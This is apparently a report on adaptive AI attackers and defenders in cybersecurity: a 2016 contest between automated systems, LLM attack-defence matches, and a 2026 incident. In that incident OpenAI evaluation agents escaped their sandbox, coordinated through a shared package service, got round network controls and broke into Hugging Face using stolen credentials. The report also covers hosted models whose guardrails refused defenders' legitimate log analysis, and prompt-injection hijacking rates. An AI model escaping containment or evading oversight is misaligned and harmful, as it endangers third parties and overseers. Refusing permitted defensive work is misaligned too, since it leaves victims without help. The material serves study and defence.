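On 4 August 2016, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held a tournament in Las Vegas for programs that, unlike the trading programs in the Flash Crash six years earlier, had instructions to harm one another. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* calls it the world's first all-computer game of capture the flag, a type of contest in which security experts attack and defend software. Seven systems competed for nearly $4 million in prizes.

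### The Cyber Grand Challenge

The systems had to find flaws in a set of programs, install repaired versions of their own copies, and exploit the flaws in their rivals' copies, all without human help. In a 24-hour qualifying round in June 2015, 28 teams found flaws in more than 99 of 131 programs, according to *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) by LegitBS, which ran the tournament for human hackers at the DEF CON conference. In the final, the systems were in their 29th round after three hours, or about six minutes a round, according to *Lights, Not Las Vegas Style, August 4th, noon PDT*, a report from the hall.

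The broadcast of the final showed two contradictory scoring formulas. fuzyll, in *The Only Winning Move*, traced this one to a brochure for the event:

score = availability × security × evaluation × 100

A system's score for each program in each round was the product of its security, evaluation and availability figures, and its total was the sum of these scores. Security measured how well its copy of the program withstood attack, and evaluation measured its own attacks on rivals. Availability measured whether its copy still worked and how much the repairs had slowed it or increased its memory use. The contest needed the availability figure because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. A repair that doubled the security figure but halved the availability figure would leave the score unchanged.

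Rivals could also see each other's repairs. The human tournament at DEF CON that year used the same format, and LegitBS (2016) explained the rule with an example. One team repairs its copy of a program. The team is penalized for installing the repair, although any attack on the program fails automatically during the changeover. Every other team can then get the repaired program. A second team has already fixed the same flaw in a version it is still working on, but it sees that its rival's version is smaller and faster and copies that instead.

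A good repair could therefore help the opposition. A rival could also compare the repaired program with the original, work out where the flaw had been, and attack anyone who had not yet fixed it. The contestants had a reason to make their repairs hard to read, and slides from ISSISP (2017), a computer-security summer school, list "anti-analysis techniques" among the defences in the contest. The same slides give each system's rank on the three factors:

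| System | Final place | Availability | Defence | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Xandra | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Mechaphish | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Rubeus | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Galactica | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Jima | 6 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Crspy | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the Cyber Grand Challenge despite ranking sixth of seven in both attack and defence. DARPA (2016) reports that it then became the first machine invited to the DEF CON tournament. Mechaphish was the best attacker and second-best defender but came third. Jima was the worst at both but still finished ahead of Crspy. Final place had a rank correlation of 0.75 with availability, 0.39 with defence and 0.14 with attack, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. These figures are rough because there were only seven systems, and ranks hide how large the differences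 were.

Testing the systems only for attack and defence would not have predicted the winner. However, the rankings don't show whether any system did something its developers had not planned. Copying a rival's repair was not novel behaviour in this report's sense, because LegitBS had described it before the DEF CON tournament began.

### Attack and defence with language models

Nine years later, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran a similar contest between language models in *Cybersecurity AI*. They held 23 matches on Hack The Box, a commercial platform for security training. In each match, two teams received identical Linux machines with security flaws. Each team had one agent to defend its machine and another to attack its opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent could log in with full control of its machine, while the attacking agent started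 with only the other machine's network address.

A match lasted 15 minutes. A team could earn up to 300 points for capturing files from the opponent's machine and up to 200 for keeping its own services running. The researchers then counted successes in several ways:

| What counts as success | Teams (of 46) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker gets into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| The defender patches at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
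| The defender patches a flaw and keeps full availability | 11 | 23.9% |
| The defender does both and the opponent never gets in | 7 | 15.2% |

By the simplest count, defenders succeeded almost twice as often as attackers. If the two rates were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. When defenders also had to keep the services running, their success rate fell slightly below the attackers', a difference that could easily be due to chance.

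Balassone and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that AI inherently favours attackers, but they have too little data to settle the matter. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers' favour, so either side could have a substantial advantage. Patching one flaw is also a different task from breaking into a machine, and the researchers had no list of each machine's flaws from which to judge how hard either task was.

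Even the defenders' initial advantage is less certain than the statistical test indicates, because the test treats the 46 teams as independent. Both teams in a match defended the same machine, and in 16 of the 23 matches either both patched a flaw or neither did. If the teams had been independent, this would have happened in about 12 matches. Some machines were evidently easier to patch than others, so the 46 results provide less information than 46 independent trials would.

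The fall in the defenders' rate also depends on how much lost availability the researchers counted as failure. Of the 14 teams that patched a flaw but lost availability points, five still earned more than 80% of the availability points. Counting those five as successes would raise the defenders' rate to 35%, above the attackers' 28%. A business might accept a few minutes' outage of its website but not of its payment system, so the right threshold depends on the service.

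Patching probably caused only part of the lost availability. Eleven of the 25 teams that patched something had full availability, compared with 14 of the 21 that patched nothing. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, which broke services. In one match, neither attacker got in and both defenders patched a flaw, yet the final score was 50 to 0 because the defended machines had failed so many availability checks. Failed checks also decided most of the other wins. Of the 23 matches, 12 ended in draws, and only three of the 11 wins came from capturing files.

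In the earlier experiment with a pharmacy website, a defender that had the attacker's reports broke nothing, which suggests that an agent does less damage when it knows exactly where the flaw is. The defenders in these matches had to find the flaws themselves.

The two sides showed little sign of adapting to each other. Attackers had little time in fifteen minutes to notice a patch and find another way in, and Balassone and colleagues recommend that later studies record when each side succeeds. People also had to step in when agents got stuck, for example when an attacker could not open a remote command line. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI, the agent software they tested. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) uses the same software for 20-minute matches between different models, which avoids having one model play both sides.

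### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked a company that had not agreed to take part. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without direct access to the internet. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the rest.

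OpenAI had removed some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents had been set to refuse fewer requests, and they ran without the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work in OpenAI's products or the second model that reviews risky actions. Alarms on OpenAI's computers and networks still worked. In its August technical report, OpenAI says that its review model would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. It also found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI ran these experiments itself after the incident.

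#### The warnings at OpenAI

The trouble began in training on 12 May, when an agent needed a file it could not reach. It left a note in Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages to many agents at once, asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and by 26 May some agents had used the service to reach the internet.

On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A network alarm went off the next day. OpenAI's staff traced it to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service and it failed. Staff investigated, discovered the break-in, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next two days they closed the routes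 the agents had used and restricted what agents could ask the service to do. The leaders of incident response still did not realise how important the message board was. OpenAI resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

The agents found a new way to exchange messages on 8 July, and soon afterwards a new route to the internet. Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. ExploitGym includes 198 tasks that no OpenAI model has ever solved, some of which may have no solution. These make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the research organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to the report, they apparently joined mainly to learn how an automated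 scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check whether they had reached each answer in the intended way.

#### Five days of attacks

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an IT company's summary of that work, breaks them down by day:

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
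| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up a base elsewhere |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for a way in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Running commands on Hugging Face's machines and gaining wider access |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network with stolen credentials |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data and trying to keep access |

The base was a public code-testing service running on a third company's cloud. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board, where agents in later runs could use them.

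Hugging Face automatically processes uploaded datasets. On 11 July an agent uploaded one that made the company's machines return private files, including credentials. The agents then used a second flaw in the same system to run their own commands. They installed a small program that checked for new instructions every five seconds. That evening they obtained a credential to which someone had mistakenly given administrator rights over several clusters (groups of servers that work together). By OpenAI's account, the agents went from running code in one isolated process to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours.

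In all, the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also tried to tamper with the company's software through a proposed code change, but the change was never merged or released. The only customer content they reached was five datasets of solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym, a related set of tests.

Most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed. Hugging Face says in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) that a capable human attacker could have found and exploited the same weaknesses. The agents differed from a human attacker in how many paths they tried and how quickly they replaced those that failed. They were also careful with destructive commands. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that every such command they sent to the company's cloud service used a setting that simulates the action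 without carrying it out.

#### The alarm and the response

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate likely attacks from routine activity in its security signals. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this system flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals. The disclosure is dated Thursday 16 July and says the company detected the intrusion earlier that week, which suggests that detection came on or around Monday 13 July, when the agents had already been inside for two days.

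In the company's other account, a technical timeline summarised by noze, several security tools detected parts of the attack while it was under way, but none of the alerts received a high enough priority and nobody connected them in time. Both accounts can be true if the system made the connection late. The busiest part of the attack also fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day.

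On 13 July the security team cut the agents' network access. The last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC that day. Staff closed the flaws in the dataset system, rebuilt the machines the agents had broken into and replaced the stolen credentials. While stopping the attack, they also recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside service the agents had used as a base.

OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data were affected. Two days later an alarm revealed that agents had also broken into OpenAI's own research computers. Its investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these because they had been used in the attack on its systems. Willison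 (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

The matching credentials are good evidence that both accounts describe the same attack. Wijk and colleagues independently examined the agents' messages and reasoning but did not check OpenAI's report or investigation, so much of the detail about what happened on the two companies' systems comes from the companies themselves.

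### Guardrails that stopped the defenders

Reading thousands of actions by hand would have taken days, so Hugging Face wanted language models to do it. It first tried leading models that their developers run as online services, but the models' guardrails blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and the guardrails treated analysing an attack as equivalent to launching one.

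The defenders switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. GLM helped them decode the agents' programs, reconstruct the order of events and list the exposed credentials. Hugging Face says the work took hours instead of the usual days. Because the defenders ran the model themselves, the analysis didn't send any of the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

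The safeguards hindered the defender but not the attacker. OpenAI had switched off its classifiers to measure how well its models could attack, while Anthropic's were on and stopped a victim from studying the attack. Neither company had intended to help an attacker, and neither could have discovered the problem by testing only its own model. Hugging Face did not know at the time which model was behind the attack, but it noted that no usage policy bound the attacker.

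A guardrail that blocks attack code will also do so in an ordinary test, and over-refusal was already a familiar problem, so the refusals were not strictly new behaviour. Model developers had also foreseen that some security work would need an exception. Carrier Management (2026) quotes a post in which Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, complained about having to apply to a closed programme for vetted users when defenders need such tools within hours or even minutes. Hugging Face had not anticipated that it would need an exception in the middle of an incident.

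It is hard for a developer to exempt a defender from its guardrails during an attack, because an attacker can also claim to be investigating one and may send identical code. A guardrail that allowed requests based on that claim would let both through. Checking users in advance avoids this problem, but it helps only those who applied before they were attacked. An open-weight model is always available to both defenders and attackers. Hugging Face advises companies to choose and test such a model before they need it, and says that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

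The lockout probably did more to delay the investigation than to prolong the attack, since the blocked requests were for analysing logs. It might have been more serious for a smaller company. Hugging Face had the staff and computers to run a large model at short notice, which many organisations lack.

### How much the two sides adapted

The best evidence that the attackers responded to containment comes from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI closed the agents' routes on 5 and 6 July, and within two days of the evaluations restarting, agents had found new ones. On 9 July, one agent tried to reach the internet, ran into OpenAI's network controls and then found a way past them within the same session.

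The wider change of course is harder to interpret because the agents that found the new message channel came from new runs and may never have seen the old route close. But OpenAI had trained the model behind them during the weeks when the earlier message board existed. Its later review found that during training the model had increasingly probed systems outside its task and shared information it was not supposed to share, and that some of this behaviour had earned rewards. The agents may therefore have started with a habit of looking for such routes, which would make blocking any particular one less effective. The defenders in this case were people, who made the fixes and decided on 27 June to let the run continue.

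The evidence that the attacking agents responded to the defenders is weaker at Hugging Face. The company says that the agents "switched channels when they were blocked", and noze describes them using a relay when they could not connect directly. However, the blocks may have come from network rules already in place before the attack, so these changes do not show that the agents reacted to anything the defenders did during it. The recorded activity ended after the one clearly dated countermeasure, cutting off network access on 13 July.

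The defenders' language models did not take part in an ongoing contest either. One helped raise the alarm, and GLM 5.2 analysed the attack from logs, some of which staff recovered only while stopping it. The repairs and stricter controls came too late to affect these agents, though they will affect the next intruder. For most of the attack, then, only the attacking side was adapting, whereas in the experiments attacker and defender took turns to improve. The difference in speed may be one reason. The agents' program checked for new instructions every five seconds, while the alarm that mattered took about two days.

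Activity fell from 7,677 actions on 11 July to 3,892 and then 1,130 on the following days. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, before the security team cut off access, but could not establish why. Activity may therefore have fallen because fewer agents were still attacking, rather than because the defenders were gradually gaining control.

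## Testing and limiting a deployed security tool

Suppose a company tests a defender system on 300 attacks before installing it, and the system handles all of them correctly. A system with a true failure rate of 1% would do this only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. After any large number of trials without a failure, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

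With a 1% limit, a tool that makes 2,000 automated decisions a day could still fail 20 times a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the company would need about 6,000 trials without a failure.

Repeating a test can provide less evidence than running a new one. For example, the 720 failed attacks on Claude Code's auto mode came from 72 scenarios, each tried ten times. Treating all 720 attempts as independent gives an upper limit of 0.4% on the attack success rate. But if each scenario always has the same outcome, the repeats add no evidence and the limit is about 4%.

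The calculation also assumes that the attacks in the test are a fair sample of those the tool will face, which stops being true when the attacker adapts. Suppose the tool always misjudges one kind of attack in every hundred and handles the rest correctly. An attacker who tries kinds at random has an even chance of finding one the tool misjudges within 69 attempts. The attacker can then use that kind every time, which raises the tool's failure rate against them from 1% to 100% even though the tool hasn't changed.

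The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measured how much more often prompt injection succeeds when attackers adapt to a specific model. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes attacks on an office assistant built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks for this model using some of the assistant's tasks, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging systems, although the testers had not developed them there.

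CAISI also tried to make the assistant do five harmful tasks, with 25 attempts at each attack. On average, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time, and at least one of the 25 attempts succeeded 80% of the time. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded, so some attacks must have had very little chance of working even when repeated. An attacker whose attack keeps failing probably gains more by changing it than by trying it again.

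### Designing a joint test

A joint test pairs the tool with an attacker that adapts to it. To identify behaviour that arises only from the pairing, testers need three runs: the tool against recorded attacks, the attacker against an undefended copy of the network, and the two together. In the earlier example of a tool that locks suspicious accounts, only the third run would have shown that the whole staff could lose access. The designers should also list beforehand every behaviour they think possible. Without that list, nobody can tell afterwards whether an unwelcome behaviour was also unexpected.

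The third run is worth doing twice, once with the tool's rules and memory frozen and once with them updating as they would in use. Freezing them gives the attacker a fixed target, and so a good chance of finding any weakness. Letting them update can show whether the tool's corrections last and whether the two sides start to keep adapting to each other's changes.

The testers should report how many attempts and how much computing power the attacker used, because any tool can look safe when the attacker has too little of either. They should also check that the attacker can beat a weaker version of the tool, since an attacker that never succeeds may have failed because it had nothing to learn from. Even if the tool does well, a different attacker might find weaknesses that this one missed.

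#### Varied opponents

Testing a tool against varied opponents can reveal that it has specialised in one kind of attacker, or has lost the ability to handle an earlier kind. Some of the opponents should be held out from training.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people in a public contest made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and that they succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A tester who can use only a few opponents should therefore develop some of them against the strongest defences available.

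The number of opponents matters as well as the number of attacks. If ten held-out opponents all fail, the 95% upper limit on the share of such opponents that could win is 26%, even if each made thousands of attempts. That limit applies only to opponents similar to the ten. Once the developers use an opponent's results to fix the tool, that opponent is no longer held out, so they need a new one for the next test.

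#### Long runs

Some failures build up slowly. In the simple model of escalation, a loop gain of 1.01 raises the intensity of a conflict by about 10% in ten rounds, which testers could easily mistake for chance. After 70 rounds, the intensity has doubled. Long runs can also reveal cycling, and rules that become more restrictive as the tool adds to them.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, makes the same point about groups of agents in general. Failures that come from interaction often take several rounds to emerge and spread, so a test made up of separate questions and answers will usually miss them.

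Long runs are expensive, and when a failure takes a whole run to develop, each run counts as only one trial. Showing that such a failure occurs in less than 1% of runs would take 300 runs without one. Reid and colleagues add that the number of possible states multiplies with each extra agent, and that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so testers have to repeat every set-up. No affordable run will last long enough to reveal an attacker who waits for months before acting.

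#### Service availability

A security tool scored only on the attacks it stops can do well by breaking the service it protects, while scoring only availability encourages it to neglect security. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the example of an agent told to maximise uptime, which might disable security updates because they require a restart.

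Testers should therefore score both and report the scores separately, so that a buyer can see the trade-off. A single average can also hide which attacks succeeded. The five tasks behind CAISI's 57% ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, and a company would care far more about the malicious program.

Availability scores show when repairs or lockouts stop people working, but not when a tool does damage that leaves every measured service running, such as sending customer records to the wrong address or causing an outage at another company.

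#### Retesting after updates

An update to either the attacker or the defender can make an old test result useless. CAISI tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor. A retest with only those attacks would have shown a clear improvement and missed the 81% success rate of the strongest new attack.

Stored attacks are still worth running after every change to the tool's rules, memory or model, because they take little effort and show whether an old weakness has come back. The full joint test can wait for bigger changes, including the release of a more capable model that attackers could use. Between tests, the tool keeps saving lessons and attackers keep working, so failures can appear that the last test could not have revealed.

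### Racing in a sandbox first

A company could let the tool and an attacker adapt to each other in a sandbox, where failures do little harm, before it connects the tool to a live network. If the two lock every account in a simulated company, nobody loses a day's work, and the testers can repeat the test with a limit on the number of locks.

A race may also give a rough forecast. If it resembles the races in Core War, it is more likely to predict how much disruption to expect than which commands an attacker will type.

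#### What the sandbox leaves out

A real network contains other vendors' tools, suppliers' systems and customers, some of whom now use their own agents, and any of these may react to what the security tool does. Reid and colleagues describe a wide gap between what testers evaluate before deployment and what happens in use, partly because the boundary of the system under test is hard to define.

One suggestion is to start with a few agents and a short list of permitted actions, then add more as confidence grows. Another is chaos testing, in which testers deliberately break parts of the system. They might disconnect an agent, delay its replies or feed it contradictory results, then see whether the rest of the system contains the fault or makes it worse. These tests only show how the system handles the kinds of faults the testers thought of.

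Staff can run the tool silently on live traffic, recording its decisions without anything acting on them. This restores the real surroundings, but the attacker never encounters the tool's responses, so the test can't show how the attacker and the tool would change each other's behaviour.

Written scenarios can cover third parties that are impractical to simulate. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, used scenarios to identify risks in an electricity grid run by AI agents, including herding by trading agents. They point out that a system can behave badly even when every component behaves well. A company could work through what happens if its tool blocks an attacking agent and the agent moves to a supplier's network. This kind of analysis can identify a risk but can't show how likely it is.

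The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a more systematic method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis. An analyst lists the losses the organisation wants to avoid, then asks when each of the system's actions would lead to one. For example, locking an account is safe when an intruder is using it, but not if an intruder can trigger the lock at will. An analyst could find that problem before anyone builds a sandbox.

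The agencies also warn that agents based on language models may behave differently during tests. Making tests more realistic helps, but testers may not be able to tell whether a test is realistic enough.

#### Usable attacks

The other objection is that a successful race produces a working attacker, and the company can repair only its own tool. This is a serious concern because CAISI reports that some families of attacks from the public contest carried over to other models and situations. An attack from a race could therefore work against organisations that have never heard of the race.

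The attacker can also get out. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a test environment, and the agents left it partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software from another company, as the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted in a July statement. In October, US agencies published voluntary guidance on securing such environments, which Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes as the federal government's most detailed on the subject. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten practices, among them watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down and checking containment before restarting the agents. (The NSA is the National Security Agency, and CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.)

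The strength of this objection depends on which model is used as the attacker. A company that pits a publicly available model against its own tool creates little that a criminal couldn't, as long as it keeps the results private and the sandbox closed. A laboratory that uses an unreleased model with its safeguards off takes a much bigger risk, and needs containment strong enough to hold that model. For a tool that could disrupt a business, the first kind of contest seems worth the risk, because otherwise it would first take place on the live network.

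### Limits for when prediction fails

Attackers will sometimes do things that no tester tried, but a limit on what the tool can do will still hold if ordinary software enforces it and the tool can't change it. In guidance on AI for cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said that a defensive system can open new paths for attackers if it has excessive access, relies on untrusted input or takes automatic actions without safeguards. Limiting any of these also makes the defence slower, weaker or more expensive.

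#### Narrow privileges

The agencies' joint guidance describes a hypothetical patching agent with permission to change files anywhere on company devices. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the evidence. If it had permission only to install patches, it could not have changed the logs, however persuasive the request.

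The drawback of narrowly limiting a tool is that it has to hand part of the work to another tool or a person. If it can lock accounts but not change the firewall, and stopping an attacker takes both, the attacker keeps going until another tool or a person changes the firewall. Handing over work also creates errors. Reid and colleagues cite research in which miscoordination between agents accounted for roughly a third of the failures in multi-agent systems.

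A company could split a tool into one agent that reads untrusted text and another that acts. An attacker's planted text can then change only the first agent's report. But the second agent may follow instructions in that report, because language models tend to accept the requests they receive as legitimate. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest checking again that each privileged action is authorized, which takes more time.

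#### Reversible actions

A tool that wrongly isolates a machine does less lasting harm than one that wrongly wipes it. The company can also keep earlier versions of the tool's rules and memory and restore them if the tool starts to misbehave.

Reversible actions are often weaker, since an intruder may still control an isolated machine when it is reconnected, and undoing a bad patch reopens the flaw it was meant to close. Some effects can't be undone, such as what an attacker learns from seeing a machine isolated. Li and Zhu note that isolating a compromised machine reduces the immediate risk but may tell the attacker that the defender has noticed.

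#### Rate limits and pauses

If a tool can lock at most five accounts a minute, and staff take 20 minutes to stop it when something goes wrong, it can lock at most 100 accounts in that time. The limit also weakens escalation, because the tool's response can't keep growing in proportion to the attack.

If a limit on how fast the tool can lock accounts is in place, the tool needs an hour to lock 300 accounts that an intruder has taken over. An intruder who knows about the limit can use it up by provoking false alarms on accounts that don't matter, then use the others before the tool can lock them.

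Pausing a security tool has a similar weakness because it stops only the defender, unlike the trading pause in the Flash Crash, which stopped both buyers and sellers. The joint guidance recommends that agents stop and ask a person by default when they are uncertain. Stopping is nearly always safe for an agent that books travel, but it may leave the network open if the agent's job is to keep intruders out. An attacker who can make such a tool uncertain could then switch it off. The safe default therefore has to differ by action. For example, a tool might keep existing blocks in place while it waits but make no new ones.

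#### Varied models

Using different models for different tools makes it less likely that the tools will all make the same mistake, but their mistakes still aren't independent. Reid and colleagues cite a study of over 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

In another example, agents from several companies were organising an event in a shared digital workspace. One invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with the list's name, and the rest took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, even though people kept telling them it didn't exist. The mixture of models did not stop the error from spreading.

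A company that uses two models also needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose each model misses 5% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless events, and their errors are independent. If either model can lock an account, the pair misses only 0.25% of attacks but locks accounts after about 4% of harmless events. If both must agree, false alarms fall to 0.04% but missed attacks rise to nearly 10%. The benefit would be smaller in both cases if the models tended to make the same mistakes. The company also has to test, maintain and pay for both models.

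#### A fallback model

Hugging Face needed a second model when guardrails blocked its investigation. A company that chooses a fallback model in advance avoids searching for one during an attack, but it needs hardware to run the model and staff who have practised using it. It also needs to test the fallback separately, because the model will read text that the attacker wrote. Testing is particularly important for open-weight models. CAISI found that those from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading US models, and it tricked some of them into running malicious software and sending out users' login details.

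### The dispute over human approval

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a person to approve any action where a mistake could do serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting important records. They say designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need approval. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) stressed human review where an agent might affect third-party services or other users. Li and Zhu point out that people can also know things that aren't in the logs, such as how much the business depends on a particular machine. They suggest adjustable autonomy, in which the tool handles routine cases alone and passes ambiguous or high-impact ones to an analyst.

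Critics of approval have two complaints, one of which is that it is too slow. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) warns that attackers may use AI to develop an exploit within hours and attack many victims at once. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported in December that the US agency had issued new defensive guidance as such attacks spread. The program that the agents installed at Hugging Face checked for instructions every five seconds, so a half-hour wait for approval would have given it 360 chances to receive new ones.

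The other complaint is that people approve almost anything. In Anthropic's study, only 13.6% of paid testers rejected a dangerous command. According to Reid and colleagues, reviewers come to trust the automated system and stop forming their own view, then repeated requests tire them until they approve by reflex. Eventually they may lose the skill to judge the requests.

A simple calculation shows where the two sides differ. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, D the damage an attack does while the tool waits for approval, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. Let r be the share of mistaken actions that the reviewer rejects. If the reviewer never rejects a justified action, approval is worthwhile when

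r(1 − p)C > pD

The left side is the average saving from mistakes the reviewer catches, and the right side is the average cost of waiting. Suppose half of the alerts are real, a mistaken shutdown costs $100,000, and delaying the response to a real alert costs $20,000. The delay then costs $10,000 per alert on average. A reviewer who catches every mistake saves an average of $50,000, but one who catches only 13.6% saves $6,800, so requiring that reviewer's approval does more harm than good. If a mistaken shutdown would cost $1 million, the same reviewer saves an average of $68,000, which is more than the delay costs.

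People who favour approval tend to be thinking of damaging mistakes and attentive reviewers, while critics are thinking of fast attackers and tired reviewers. Both can be right, depending on the action. Locking one account for ten minutes does little harm if it is a mistake, so it makes sense to let the tool do it immediately. Shutting down a payment system can justify waiting for approval.

The 13.6% figure comes from people supervising a coding agent. The figure for trained security analysts could be much higher. Reid and colleagues suggest that a company measure its own figure by slipping known mistakes into the approval queue. They also propose a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the company slows the agents, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. During an attack, slowing the agents may help the attacker, who can also flood the queue with false alarms.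 The extra alarms lengthen the delay and make reviewers less attentive, so a company should measure r under the workload it expects during an attack.

As a compromise, the tool can take a small, temporary step and ask a person to approve anything larger. For example, it might isolate a machine for ten minutes while an analyst decides whether to keep it isolated. The company still has to choose what happens if nobody answers. Ending the isolation favours the attacker, while extending it lets the tool take the more disruptive step without approval.

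### What official guidance asks for

Australian and US agencies have published much guidance on AI agents since the start of 2025. Many recent US titles refer to "super intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order required federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". These documents also cover ordinary AI systems.

Reid and colleagues deal most directly with interaction between agents. Their main advice on testing is to evaluate the assembled system, because individually safe agents may not be safe together. They offer a range of controls and leave each organisation to choose, since the right ones depend on what could go wrong and how serious the harm would be.

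NIST is working on more specific controls through *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, a project to adapt its standard catalogue of security controls to AI. It plans separate versions for single agents and for systems of several agents.

| Guidance | Advice on testing | Treatment of adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, January 2025 | Fit attacks to the model, repeat them and use held-out tasks | The attacker adapts while the model stays fixed |
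| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026 | Use sandboxes, simulated attacks and continuous evaluation | Mentions "multi-agent red teaming or chaos testing" without a method |
| Reid and colleagues, August 2026 | Test the whole system in stages and inject faults | Lists agents' adaptation to one another among the open problems |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Monitor agents in training and evaluation, and verify containment | Focuses on agents that exceed their task without instruction |
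| NIST, control overlays | Plans controls for multi-agent systems | Lists no multi-agent draft as of 20 October 2026 |

None of these documents requires an organisation to test an attacker and a defender that both adapt. The October practices are voluntary, and the others offer advice or are still being prepared. The joint guidance comes closest by suggesting multi-agent red teaming, in which several agents take part in a simulated attack. An organisation could follow that suggestion with a fixed set of attacking agents or a defender that never updates. CAISI's advice describes the attacker more precisely but covers only one side adapting.

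The October practices would help a company contain a sandbox race, but they cover only actions that neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take. They exclude cases where a defender system follows text planted by an attacker, although the damage could be the same.

More guidance is coming. CAISI (2026) asked the public in January how to measure and improve the security of agents. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative will support industry standards, shared protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports plans to update the agency's guidelines on responding to cyber incidents. In November NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce their effects, with comments open until 18 December. Shared terms would make joint tests easier to compare, but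 someone would still have to specify them.

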